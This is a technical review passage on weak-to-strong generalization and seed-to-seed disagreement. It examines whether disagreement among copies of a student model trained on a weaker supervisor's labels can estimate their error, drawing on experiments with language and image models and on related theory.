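A real supervisor doesn't usually mislabel images at random. A supervising network with fixed weights gives the same image the same label every time, so its mistakes depend on the image. Whether those mistakes look random to a student depends on which images the student can tell apart.

Suppose a supervisor calls every dark-furred cat an object, and 30 percent of cats have dark fur. Consider two kinds of student, both trained until they fit these labels, with copies that see separate samples. If the pointwise conjecture holds:

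- A student that recognises cats but not the colour of their fur learns that 30 percent of cats are objects. Each copy is wrong on 30 percent of cats, and two copies disagree on 42 percent.
- A student that also recognises dark fur learns the supervisor's rule exactly. Each copy is again wrong on 30 percent of cats, but the copies never disagree.

Both kinds of student learn from the same labels and have the same error, but disagreement does not reveal the error in the more discerning student. A developer who replaced the first student with the second would see disagreement on cats fall from 42 percent to zero and might conclude that the problem was solved.

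Nakkiran and Bansal also trained a ResNet18 teacher on n correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, had it label k others, and trained a ResNet18 student on those. When k was at most half of n, the student was about as accurate as a network trained on k correct labels, despite the teacher's mistakes. When k was larger, it was less accurate than that network, and its error seemed to depend only on the smaller of n and k. Beyond a certain point, more labels from the same teacher did not make the student more accurate than the teacher. Unlike the language models in most weak-to-strong experiments, the student was not pretrained, so it had no earlier knowledge with which to correct its teacher.

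## Language models taught by a weaker language model

A pretrained language model may be able to answer a question correctly even when its weak supervisor gets it wrong. The more often it gives the supervisor's answer anyway, the less two copies of it can disagree. The misfit is the number of inputs on which a copy's answer differs from the supervisor's, and two copies can disagree on at most twice that many inputs, so copies that imitated the supervisor perfectly would never disagree.

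In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied this with models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The models are old by now, but the study looked closely at which of a supervisor's mistakes a student repeats. It used three kinds of task:

- 22 language data sets, covering subjects such as ethics and commonsense reasoning, which they converted to yes-or-no questions.
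- Chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best next move.
- Pairs of chatbot replies, where the model had to predict which one a person preferred. OpenAI used these data to train ChatGPT.

For each pair of supervisor and student, they trained the student once on weak labels and once on correct labels. They then calculated the share of the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the correctly trained student that the weakly trained student recovered. If the supervisor is right 70 percent of the time and the correctly trained student 90 percent, a weakly trained student that is right 80 percent of the time has recovered half the gap.

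Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess, they recovered from about zero with the smallest supervisors to more than 40 percent when the supervisor and student were close in size. On the chatbot replies, they usually recovered about 10 percent.

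A student can improve on its supervisor only by giving different answers, so a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy requires a misfit of at least 10 points. But a student with a small gain may have a large misfit if it makes nearly as many new mistakes as it corrects.

### How closely the students imitated

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor agreed, a rate equal to one minus the misfit. After ordinary training on the weak labels, agreement was consistently high on all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

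Students must therefore have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80 percent. Even if the student agrees on every question the supervisor gets right, it must also agree on 10 percent of questions that the supervisor gets wrong. The student also repeats more mistakes than it adds, because it disagrees with the supervisor on only 20 percent of questions, while the supervisor is wrong on 30 percent.

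This doesn't yet show that disagreement is too low. The misfit in the example is 20 percent, so two copies could disagree on up to 40 percent of questions, while their error could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. Disagreement would have to be lower than error only if agreement with the supervisor rose above 90 percent, making the misfit less than a third of the supervisor's error.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues found this surprising, because they had trained all the students to imitate their supervisors and larger students have more capacity to do so. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

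As students get larger, their misfit rises and their error tends to fall. The limit on disagreement rises too, which could bring disagreement closer to error if the copies correct different mistakes. But if they all correct the same mistakes, disagreement stays low however large the misfit becomes.

Pretraining gives some reason to expect copies of the student to correct the same mistakes. EleutherAI compares pretraining to a prior in Bayesian statistics. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student's prior favours the truth. Copies that start from the same pretrained weights share this prior, so they will probably depart from the weak labels on many of the same questions. They will also tend to follow incorrect labels on the same questions, where the prior is weak.

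### Imitation grows during training

Students much larger than their supervisor often began to lose accuracy before finishing one pass through the training examples. Since they had not seen any example twice, they couldn't have been memorizing individual wrong labels, so Burns and colleagues attribute the drop to students learning the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the chatbot replies and 15 on the language tasks.

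They also point out that, with unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly. Its misfit would then be zero, so copies trained with different seeds would never disagree, but each would be wrong as often as the supervisor.

Well before that point, a developer who uses disagreement to decide when to stop training could stop at the wrong time. When Shwartz and colleagues trained image networks on random wrong labels, the networks agreed less on their training images as their test accuracy fell, so falling agreement was a useful warning. Students that are all learning the same systematic mistake might instead agree more as they get worse. This is an inference from the difference between random and systematic errors, since Burns and colleagues didn't compare students trained with different seeds.

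They reduced imitation by adding a confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. In its simplest form, it has the same effect as mixing the supervisor's label with the student's current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30 percent probability of being true and the student says it is true. If both count equally, the student trains towards (30 + 100)/2 = 65 percent, so the label now supports the student's answer instead of the supervisor's.

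The confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent when the smallest supervisor taught the largest student. Students agreed with the supervisor less often, mostly because they repeated fewer of its mistakes. They also lost less accuracy late in training, so using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop gained only about 5 points.

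In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. On yes-or-no questions, this happens exactly when the student correctly answers more than half of the questions its supervisor got wrong.

The effect of the confidence loss on disagreement between copies is less clear. If the copies' early answers come mostly from shared pretraining, the loss will strengthen the same answers in every copy. But if those answers depend on the order of the first training examples, the loss may preserve differences that further training would have removed.

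The method also seems to matter less for smaller models. EleutherAI tried it with a student of 8 billion parameters and a supervisor of half a billion parameters. The method did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 data sets, but EleutherAI considers this only weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.135 in a one-sided test of the average effect).

### Mistakes that a student can and cannot imitate

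To find out which mistakes students learn, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose mistakes they could control. They ran the science questions in the SciQ data set through a language model and recorded its internal features, the numbers it computes while reading a question. They then trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use a weighted sum of these features. The weak supervisors could use only the first k features, while a student could use more.

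A student can therefore imitate such a supervisor exactly, by giving the extra features a weight of zero. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 correctly labelled examples, had them label another 13,000, and trained the students on those. They compared three kinds of weak label:

- Fully imitable mistakes, where the labels came straight from a supervisor with fewer features. Students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right.
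- Random mistakes, where the researchers flipped correct labels at random until they were as accurate as the supervisor's. Students became much more accurate than their labels.
- Mixed mistakes, where the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. Students ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so they removed the random mistakes and kept the imitable ones.

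The next table idealizes these results with invented numbers. In each row, 30 percent of the labels are wrong, and the student learns everything it can imitate and nothing else. In the mixed case, the original supervisor is wrong on 20 percent of questions and the researchers flip one label in six (all figures in percent):

| Mistakes in the labels | True error | Misfit | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
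| Fully imitable | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Mixed | 20 | 17 | 0 |

The copies do not disagree in any row, although their error ranges from 0 to 30 percent. The disagreement rate matches the error exactly for random mistakes but is useless as an estimate of it for the other two kinds. A misfit of 30 percent would allow a lot of disagreement, but there is none because all the copies differ from the weak labels on the same random flips.

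The zeros are realistic for this kind of student. Burns and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights, a problem with only one best solution. Copies trained on the same labels would all reach it, whatever their seed. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about which mistakes students imitate, but it could not have shown how often copies of a large network disagree.

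They also fine-tuned whole language models on several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes in different places. The mistakes fell on random questions, on the longest questions, or on questions that the student trained on correct labels found especially hard or easy. The students' accuracy varied widely across these sets. When the mistakes fell on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, students started imitating them much sooner than they did a real weak model's mistakes. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training.

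In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent, or from about 80 percent to about 5 percent with the confidence loss. Copies of such a student would nearly always repeat the supervisor's answer, so they should almost never disagree, and their error should be close to the supervisor's.

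This test may be closer to the situation that weak-to-strong experiments are meant to represent. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably know in detail how people behave, which could make human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's mistakes are today. Disagreement between students might then look more informative when a small model supervises them than it would if humans did.

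### When misfit equals the gain

For models that predict numbers, misfit can measure exactly how much better a student is than its supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves a relation of this kind. Write g for the correct function, w for the supervisor's predictions and s for the student's, and measure the distance between any two of them by their average squared difference. Then

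error of s ≤ error of w − misfit between s and w.

If the supervisor's mean squared error is 5 and the mean squared difference between the student's and supervisor's predictions is 3, the student's mean squared error is at most 2.

The theorem has four conditions:

1. Both error and misfit are mean squared differences.
2. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of two of them is also one of them. This is true if only the last, linear layer of the student is trained.
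3. The correct function g belongs to that set.
4. Training finds the function in the set that is closest to w over all inputs, not just the training examples.

The proof is geometric. The student s is the point of a convex set closest to w, and g is another point of the set. The angle at s between the directions to w and g is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise moving slightly from s towards g would bring the student closer to w. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from w to g equals the sum of the squared distances from w to s and from s to g if the angle is 90 degrees, and it is larger than the sum if the angle is wider. These three squared distances are, in order, the supervisor's error, the misfit and the student's error, which gives the inequality.

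In experiments on artificial data, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. The two were also roughly equal in predicting molecular properties and scoring students' essays. The pattern also held in tests on artificial data where the set of functions was not convex.

The relation is only approximate. For one set of molecules, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was 0.90 for the best student, whose true error was 1.07. For another set, the same subtraction gave −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the true error was 1.39. A relaxed version of the theorem allows for extra error when the student sees limited data or can't represent the correct function.

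Whether misfit measures a gain or a loss in accuracy also depends on which model is better. When the better model taught the worse one, misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. A developer who sees only a misfit of 3 can't tell whether the student gained 3 or lost 3 without some other reason to think the student is the better model.

Li and Cai give a more general formula for students that find the closest function they can represent. The gain is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent, minus the error the student would have even with correct labels. They describe two cases in which the supervisor's mean squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 when it can't represent the largest component of the supervisor's error, and 6 when it can.

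When error is measured by counting wrong answers, a student's gain over its teacher is smaller than its misfit, or disagreement with the teacher, whenever the student makes mistakes the teacher didn't. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that a similar relation between gain and misfit for classification may need extra terms in the training loss.

### How more disagreement can mean less error

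Under the gain-misfit relation, if the supervisor is fixed and the gain equals the misfit, a student with a larger misfit has a lower error. If disagreement between copies also rises with misfit, then more disagreement goes with less error, although it is usually read as a sign of more error. This is an inference, not a published result, and it depends on the uncertain assumption that disagreement rises with misfit.

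A simple example shows when that assumption holds. Let the supervisor be wrong on 30 percent of yes-or-no questions. Each copy corrects any one of these mistakes with probability c, independently of the other copies, and makes no new mistakes. Then

Err = 30 · (1 − c),
Mis = 30 · c, and
Dis = 30 · 2c(1 − c).

All figures in the table are percentages:

| Chance c of correcting a mistake | True error | Misfit | Disagreement |
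|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 27 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| 50 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 11.3 |
| 90 | 3 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Error falls steadily as the copies correct more mistakes, but disagreement rises until c reaches 50 percent and then falls. Below 50 percent, lower disagreement therefore goes with higher error. A developer comparing methods with c = 10 percent and c = 50 percent would see less disagreement with the first, although its error is almost twice as high. Above 50 percent, disagreement and error fall together, so the usual reading of lower disagreement as lower error is correct, though disagreement overstates the error.

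A disagreement of 5.4 percent is consistent with an error of either 27 or 3 percent. The misfit distinguishes these two cases in this example, but only because the copies make no new mistakes. In practice, a misfit of 27 percent could also come from a student that often disagrees with the supervisor when the supervisor is right.

Most of the students that Burns and colleagues trained were probably in the upper part of the table. The researchers report only a few students that agreed with their supervisor less often than they were correct. All of these were trained with the confidence loss, and they were the only students that corrected more than half of their supervisor's mistakes. The others also made some new mistakes, so they match the table only roughly.

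The pattern disappears if copies always correct the same mistakes. If every copy corrects the same half, error is still 15 percent but disagreement is zero. Disagreement would also be zero in every other row, so it couldn't be used to infer how many mistakes the copies correct. Real students are probably somewhere in between, with some mistakes that every copy repeats, some that every copy corrects and some that only some copies correct.

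The reversal also applies only among students of the same supervisor. If c stays fixed, students of a supervisor that makes half as many mistakes would have half the error and half the disagreement. A developer comparing students of different supervisors could therefore find the usual positive relation between error and disagreement, even if the relation is negative among the students of each supervisor.

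### Errors that every copy inherits

Recent theory gives another reason to expect too little disagreement. Part of a supervisor's error depends on which examples it happened to be trained on. Researchers who average over many possible supervisors count this part as variance. But students trained by the same supervisor can all inherit the same mistakes, which add to their error without making them disagree.

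Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, calculate how much of this variance a student inherits. They treat fine-tuning as linear regression on pretrained features. The supervisor learns from n noisy but otherwise correct labels and the student learns from N weak labels. Let a be the number of independent features the supervisor uses, b the number the student uses, and o the overlap between them. The supervisor's variance is proportional to a/n, and the student's to

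o/n + (b/N) · (a − o)/n.

The first term is noise in the features that the student and supervisor share, which the student inherits in full. The second is noise in features that only the supervisor uses, which the student mostly averages out. Dong and colleagues give the example of recognizing a car's make. If the supervisor uses the overall design and the student uses the logo, the supervisor's mistakes act like random noise for the student.

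With invented values of n = 1,000, N = 5,000, a = 100, b = 50 and o = 20, the supervisor's variance is 0.1. The student's is 0.02 + 0.0008 = 0.0208, about a fifth as large, but 96 percent of it comes from the supervisor through the shared features.

Copies trained on the same weak labels would be identical here, since this kind of regression has a single solution. Even copies trained on separate sets of inputs labelled by the same supervisor would share the first term and differ only through the second. The average squared difference between two of them would be about twice the second term, or 0.0016, which is 13 times smaller than the error due to variance.

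Training on more weak labels can make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and a student that are the same kind of linear model, both trained until they fit their labels exactly. The student learns too little from too few weak labels and inherits the supervisor's noise from too many, so it beats the supervisor only with an amount in between. In some cases, two separate ranges work.

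Once there are as many weak labels as weights to learn, the labels generally determine a linear student's weights, and it reproduces its supervisor. Every copy then gives the same answers, even if each was trained on different inputs, and has the same error as the supervisor. Collecting more labels from one supervisor could therefore eliminate disagreement between students without making them accurate.

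Zeinalpour and Najafi also analyse a student with more features than its supervisor. How much of the supervisor's error this student filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, weak labels or student features. If features are scarcer, extra labels help. For evidence from real language models, they cite a distillation study by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

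These calculations concern the supervisor's random errors. A systematic mistake, which retraining the supervisor would not remove, is harder to detect by counting disagreements because even students of different retrained supervisors could share it. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarizes theoretical work in which students inherit such mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct the mistakes.

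### The nearest measurement

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, came closest to measuring how much real students differ from one another. They trained language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen families on labels from smaller members of the same family. For a data set of Amazon reviews, they used five separate subsets of 10,000 examples, half for training the supervisor and half for the student, and repeated the procedure with four seeds. They then split the students' average loss into variance, which is how far individual students are from the average student, and bias, which is how far the average student is from the correct answers.

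The bias was much larger than the variance. Bias fell as student size increased, while variance changed less. Averaging the labels of several supervisors lowered the students' loss, mainly by reducing variance, which suggests that some of the differences between students came from their supervisors.

For vote shares, disagreement equals error when variance equals squared bias, and is lower than error when squared bias is larger. If the balance of bias and variance is similar in the students' answers and their loss, copies of a student would therefore disagree less often than they are wrong. Copies trained on one set of labels from one supervisor should differ even less than these students did, because the variance that Xu and colleagues measured includes differences in supervisors and training examples as well as seeds.

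Xu and colleagues measured the probabilities the students assigned, which can't give a disagreement rate because two students can assign different probabilities to an answer and still both choose it. They also trained the students for only one or two passes through the data, and students trained for longer might imitate their teacher more.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how often language models disagree when they learn from the same weak labels and differ only in seed. The claims that such students disagree much too rarely, or that they disagree less as their error rises, are still predictions.

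Newer experiments confirm that students can improve on weak supervisors, but they don't fill this gap. EleutherAI found gains on all 21 data sets where there was room for improvement. It also had students relabel their own training data and trained fresh copies on the new labels, which didn't consistently help. If most of a student's mistakes came from chance in a single training run, fresh copies might be expected to avoid some of them, but the lack of consistent improvement has other possible explanations.

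Wen and colleagues report much larger gains. On a test of which chatbot reply people prefer, the best method the researchers tuned by hand recovered 23 percent of the gap, while AI agents found one that recovered 97 percent. To recover nearly the whole gap, a student must differ from its supervisor on a share of inputs at least nearly as large as the gap in accuracy, so its copies can disagree with each other. The gains may not hold for larger models. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the noise.

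One of the agents' best methods, which recovered 93 percent of the gap, trains 16 students, each with a different seed, and averages their predictions after discarding outliers. All 16 learn from one supervisor, but each trains on a different resampling of its labels. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the students disagree, though counting this would require no further training. With correct labels for the test inputs, one could also count disagreements separately for the inputs the supervisor gets right and those it gets wrong, and see whether the students correct the same mistakes.

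## Language models fine-tuned several times on one set of labels

Copies of a pretrained language model can share most of their mistakes even when they are trained on correct labels. Researchers who count shared mistakes among students of a weak supervisor will need this overlap as a baseline, because the students would share some mistakes even without the supervisor.

Such measurements are scarce. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

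### Five copies of RoBERTa-large

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the 2019 language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The tasks come from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tests. For each of the ten pairs of fine-tuned copies, they measured how often both gave the same answer (consistency) and how often both gave the correct answer (correct-consistency). The disagreement rate is one minus consistency.

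When a task has two possible answers, the average accuracy of two copies equals the share of inputs that both get right plus half their disagreement rate. The figures for BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, satisfy this equation. Consistency is 94.78 percent, so the copies disagree on 5.22 percent of questions. Both are right on 82.44 percent, and adding half the disagreement rate, 2.61 points, gives the reported accuracy of 85.05 percent.

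Some of the other tasks fail. For MRPC the sum is 56 percent, but the reported accuracy is 90 percent. CB has three possible answers, and its reported accuracy is higher than its other figures allow. SST-2 is off by 0.2 points and the SuperGLUE version of RTE by 1.1. The table omits these four tasks, and also STS-B, where the answer is a number. For CoLA the study reports a correlation instead of accuracy, so the error here is calculated from the other two figures (all in percent):

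| Task | True error | Disagreement | Share of one copy's mistakes that another shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 15.0 | 5.2 | 83 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 14.6 | 5.8 | 80 |
| RTE, GLUE version (does one sentence follow from another?) | 16.0 | 7.2 | 77 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 8.0 | 4.0 | 75 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 5.5 | 3.2 | 71 |
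| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 31.6 | 20.9 | 67 |
| MultiRC (is a proposed answer correct?) | 21.0 | 23.8 | 43 |
| COPA (which of two causes or effects is more plausible?) | 26.8 | 32.4 | 40 |

In the first six rows, the error is 1.5 to 2.9 times the disagreement. For image classifiers trained on the same images, the error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement.

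On BoolQ, two copies give the same answer to 94.78 percent of questions and are both right on 82.44 percent, so they are both wrong on 12.34 percent. Each copy is wrong on 14.95 percent, which means that it shares about 83 percent of its mistakes with another copy, even though both were trained on the benchmark's own labels. If students of a weak supervisor shared 83 percent of their mistakes on a similar task, that alone wouldn't show that they had learned those mistakes from the supervisor. Researchers would have to compare the students with copies trained on correct labels.

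Some of the shared mistakes may also be errors in the benchmark. If a test label is wrong and every copy gives the right answer, that answer counts as a shared mistake.

### How one failed run reversed a result

MultiRC and COPA appear to show the opposite pattern, with more disagreement than error. But accuracy on both varied widely between seeds. The standard deviations were 12 and 13 percentage points, compared with 0.2 on BoolQ.

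A single failed run almost certainly caused the disagreement on MultiRC. The copies accepted 68.2 percent of the correct proposed answers on average, with a standard deviation of 38.2 points. Four copies accepting about 85 percent and one accepting none would give these figures, so the fifth copy apparently answered "no" to everything.

The reported averages and standard deviations then imply that the other four copies had an error of about 15.5 percent and disagreed with one another on about 9.2 percent of inputs, which fits the pattern of the first six tasks. The failed copy disagreed with each of the others on about 46 percent of inputs, which raised the average over all pairs to 23.8 percent.

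A developer could easily spot a copy that always says "no", even without the correct answers, and should discard any such copy before counting disagreements.

COPA's figures are consistent with one of the five copies having guessed at random. Even then, the other four would have a disagreement of about 24 percent, slightly above their error of about 21 percent. COPA has only 400 training examples, so chance may affect its results more. But training-set size explains only part of the variation between tasks. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between consistency and the logarithm of the number of training examples.

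### What the shared pretrained weights contribute

Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model start from the same weights, and fine-tuning usually changes these only a little. If the pretrained model doesn't represent a distinction that a question depends on, brief fine-tuning may not teach that distinction to any of the copies. They would then all answer as the pretrained model does and make the same mistake.

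Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, provide a way to measure this effect. They pretrained BERT, an earlier language model than RoBERTa, 25 times with different seeds, and fine-tuned the results with several seeds each. Some pairs of fine-tuned copies therefore share their pretrained weights and others don't. The table gives the three tasks for which the study also reports accuracy, averaged over five of the pretraining runs (all in percent):

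| Task | True error | Disagreement, same pretrained weights | Disagreement, different pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?) | 15.6 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 14.0 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| RTE | 34.5 | 25.7 | 27.0 |

Sharing pretrained weights lowers disagreement, but it explains less than half of the gap between disagreement and error. On MNLI, disagreement is 9.2 points below error when copies share their weights, and using different weights closes only 3.5 of those points. It closes 1.3 of 5.7 points on MRPC and 1.3 of 8.8 on RTE. Even the separately pretrained models shared the same pretraining text, design and fine-tuning examples. Any of these could lead them to the same mistakes, and so could inherently misleading questions.

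The pretrained weights matter more on unfamiliar inputs. HANS is a test designed to detect models that classify sentence pairs by superficial patterns. On its misleading examples, copies with the same pretrained weights disagreed 11.7 percent of the time, compared with 18.1 percent for copies with different pretrained weights. Accuracy on these examples varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

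In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) found a similar effect in an artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small models on geometric facts about cities, such as distances, and then fine-tuned them to compute angles between lines joining cities. The training examples never mixed cities from the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test did. Test accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent across pretraining seeds, although all the models had similar pretraining losses.

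They then fine-tuned seven of the models with fourteen seeds each. Models that had generalized badly did so again with every fine-tuning seed, and the best ones kept generalizing well. Only borderline models varied much. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal these failures, because many of the models that failed on mixed cities did well on new examples of the kind they had trained on.

A developer who starts every copy from one unlucky pretrained model could therefore get a set of copies with the same weakness. But Yang and Park report accuracies, and inaccurate copies can still disagree because they can give different wrong angles.

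### Why pretraining can also bring the rates together

On the PACS images, pretraining often brought disagreement closer to error. This need not conflict with the language results, because pretraining has two effects. It makes the copies more alike, which lowers disagreement, and more accurate, which removes many mistakes they would otherwise have shared. The second effect was larger for networks trained on cartoons and tested on paintings, where pretraining cut error from 69 to 26 percent but disagreement only from 42 to 25 percent.

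Pretrained image models don't always come this close. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* also tested using the agreement rate itself as the estimate of accuracy. For copies of CLIP with a new last layer, the estimates were off by 17 percent of the true accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, 22 percent on a newer version of the ImageNet test set, and 141 percent on satellite images from other times and places. An estimate that is too low can't be off by more than 100 percent, so at least some of the satellite estimates were far too high.

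Starting from the same pretrained model doesn't guarantee agreement either. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, fine-tuned language models on tables of data, such as credit records, written out as text. In one test, they trained several copies to classify points in a plane and changed only the seed. The copies were about equally accurate, but each gave odd answers in scattered patches, which were in different places from copy to copy. Some patches lay in regions where a model should have been confident. The task was far from ordinary language, so pretraining may have offered little guidance.

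Hamman and colleagues also measure arbitrariness, the share of inputs on which at least two copies in a set disagree. Adding copies can raise this share but never lower it, so it isn't directly comparable with the error rate. If each of 100 copies made one mistake on a different input out of 1,000, arbitrariness would be 10 percent, while error would be 0.1 percent and pairwise disagreement 0.2 percent.

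The number of classes in a task may also affect how often models disagree. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, varied the order of the examples and the starting weights separately while fine-tuning two small language models. Both factors had less influence on performance when the task had more classes. However, the paper measures how much the models' overall scores varied, not how often two models disagreed.

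### Labels written by another language model

Khan and Misri (2026) report the closest case to weak supervision in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They studied Laya, a model that reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. Laya is built on ModernBERT-large, a pretrained language model with about 395 million parameters. A much larger language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote 2,818 training messages and their labels. It then labelled each message again without seeing the original label, and Khan and Misri kept only the messages whose two labels matched.

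Four copies trained on all of these labels had an average error of 13.1 percent on 1,065 new messages. On average, two copies disagreed on 9.5 percent of the messages. When one copy was wrong, another was therefore about 27 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer than the right one.

The same language model wrote the test labels, so the 13.1 percent is a misfit, the rate at which the copies differ from their supervisor. It is 1.4 times the rate at which the copies disagree with each other, so they aren't calibrated to their supervisor. A second language model, from a different family, disagreed with 3.5 percent of the test labels. The copies' error would be about 14.1 percent if judged by that model's answers. Neither 13.1 nor 14.1 percent is a true error rate, since no person checked the labels. The supervisor is also much larger than the student.

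Khan and Misri then replaced 20 percent of the training labels with wrong ones, in two ways, and left the test labels unchanged:

- Random noise replaced the label with any other option. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points.
- Confusable-pair noise replaced each option with one fixed alternative, the one that models trained on the original labels most often confused with it. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

Confusable-pair noise, a form of asymmetric noise, more closely imitates a supervisor that makes systematic mistakes. The model still learned less than half of this noise. If it had repeated the wrong labels on new messages as often as they occurred in training, accuracy would have fallen by roughly 17 points. Khan and Misri trained the model for only four passes through the data, which may have limited how much of the noise it learned.

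Each of these noisy runs had only one seed, so the study can't show how often two copies trained on the same wrong labels would disagree. The model trained with confusable-pair noise differed from a model trained on the original labels on 13.9 percent of messages, but those two models were trained on different labels. Training a second seed on the same noisy labels would make it possible to measure the disagreement. If the two copies still disagreed on about 9.5 percent of messages while error rose to about 20 percent, they would share most of the added mistakes.

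The model's stated confidence was no better a guide. Average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy with the original labels, 12.3 points below it with random noise, and 7.2 points below it with confusable-pair noise. A developer who relied on confidence would have underestimated the models trained on noisy labels. Part of this may come from the trainer, which adjusted each model's confidence using a sample with the same share of wrong labels.

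### Deciding when two written answers are the same

Classifiers choose from a fixed list, so any disagreement between two of them is clear. Many language models write free-form answers instead, and their disagreement rate depends on which answers count as the same.

*Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) shows how much the definition matters, without any retraining. It ran each model ten times on the same school maths problems from the GSM8K data set, always choosing the likeliest next piece of text. The runs could still differ, because the chip didn't always add numbers in the same order and the rounding varied. Compared with the first run, later runs differed as follows:

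| What counts as a difference | Share of 2,700 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Any difference in the text | 17.3% |
| A different final answer | 5.6% |
| One answer right and the other wrong | 3.1% |

The final answers differed in 151 comparisons. One answer was right in 84 of these, and both were wrong in the other 67. A developer without the correct answers could count the 151 differences but couldn't tell how many were of each kind.

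To compare disagreement with error, the developer has to use the same rule for deciding whether two answers match. Suppose one copy writes "Paris" and another writes "the capital of France". If the grader accepts both answers but the disagreement count requires identical wording, two copies that are always right could disagree on every question. Disagreement could then exceed twice the error, which is impossible when both are measured with the same rule.

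Part of the disagreement between copies trained with different seeds may come from variation that remains even when the seed and settings are the same. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four models twice on 6,596 differently worded GSM8K problems, with identical settings, and between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the results changed from right to wrong or back. Training also varies. In *AQLoRA* (2026), the accuracy of three training runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, compared with 0.25 points for six runs with different seeds. A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee identical copies, but this doesn't invalidate the disagreement count, since the calibration theorem allows any source of randomness.

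Another option is to give partial credit. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write short answers to questions about a passage, and scored how much a copy's wording overlapped with another copy's and with the correct answer. On this task, changing only the order of the examples worked about as well as changing the starting values of the added weights, though it had worked much less well in the study's classification tests. The study suggests that copies free to write any words have more room to differ. But partial credit doesn't fit the theorem, which counts each answer as either right or wrong.

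Other studies of models that write text report only overall scores, which can't be used to calculate a disagreement rate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 for a small Llama model fine-tuned with five seeds.

### How precise a disagreement count is

If two copies disagree on a share d of n randomly chosen inputs, the standard error of that share is √(d(1 − d)/n). For a test set of 1,000 inputs, this gives (in percentage points):

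| Disagreement rate | Standard error | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | ±1.4 |
| 10% | 0.9 | ±1.9 |
| 20% | 1.3 | ±2.5 |
| 30% | 1.4 | ±2.8 |

If the copies never disagree on 1,000 inputs, we can be 95 percent confident only that their disagreement rate is below about 0.3 percent.

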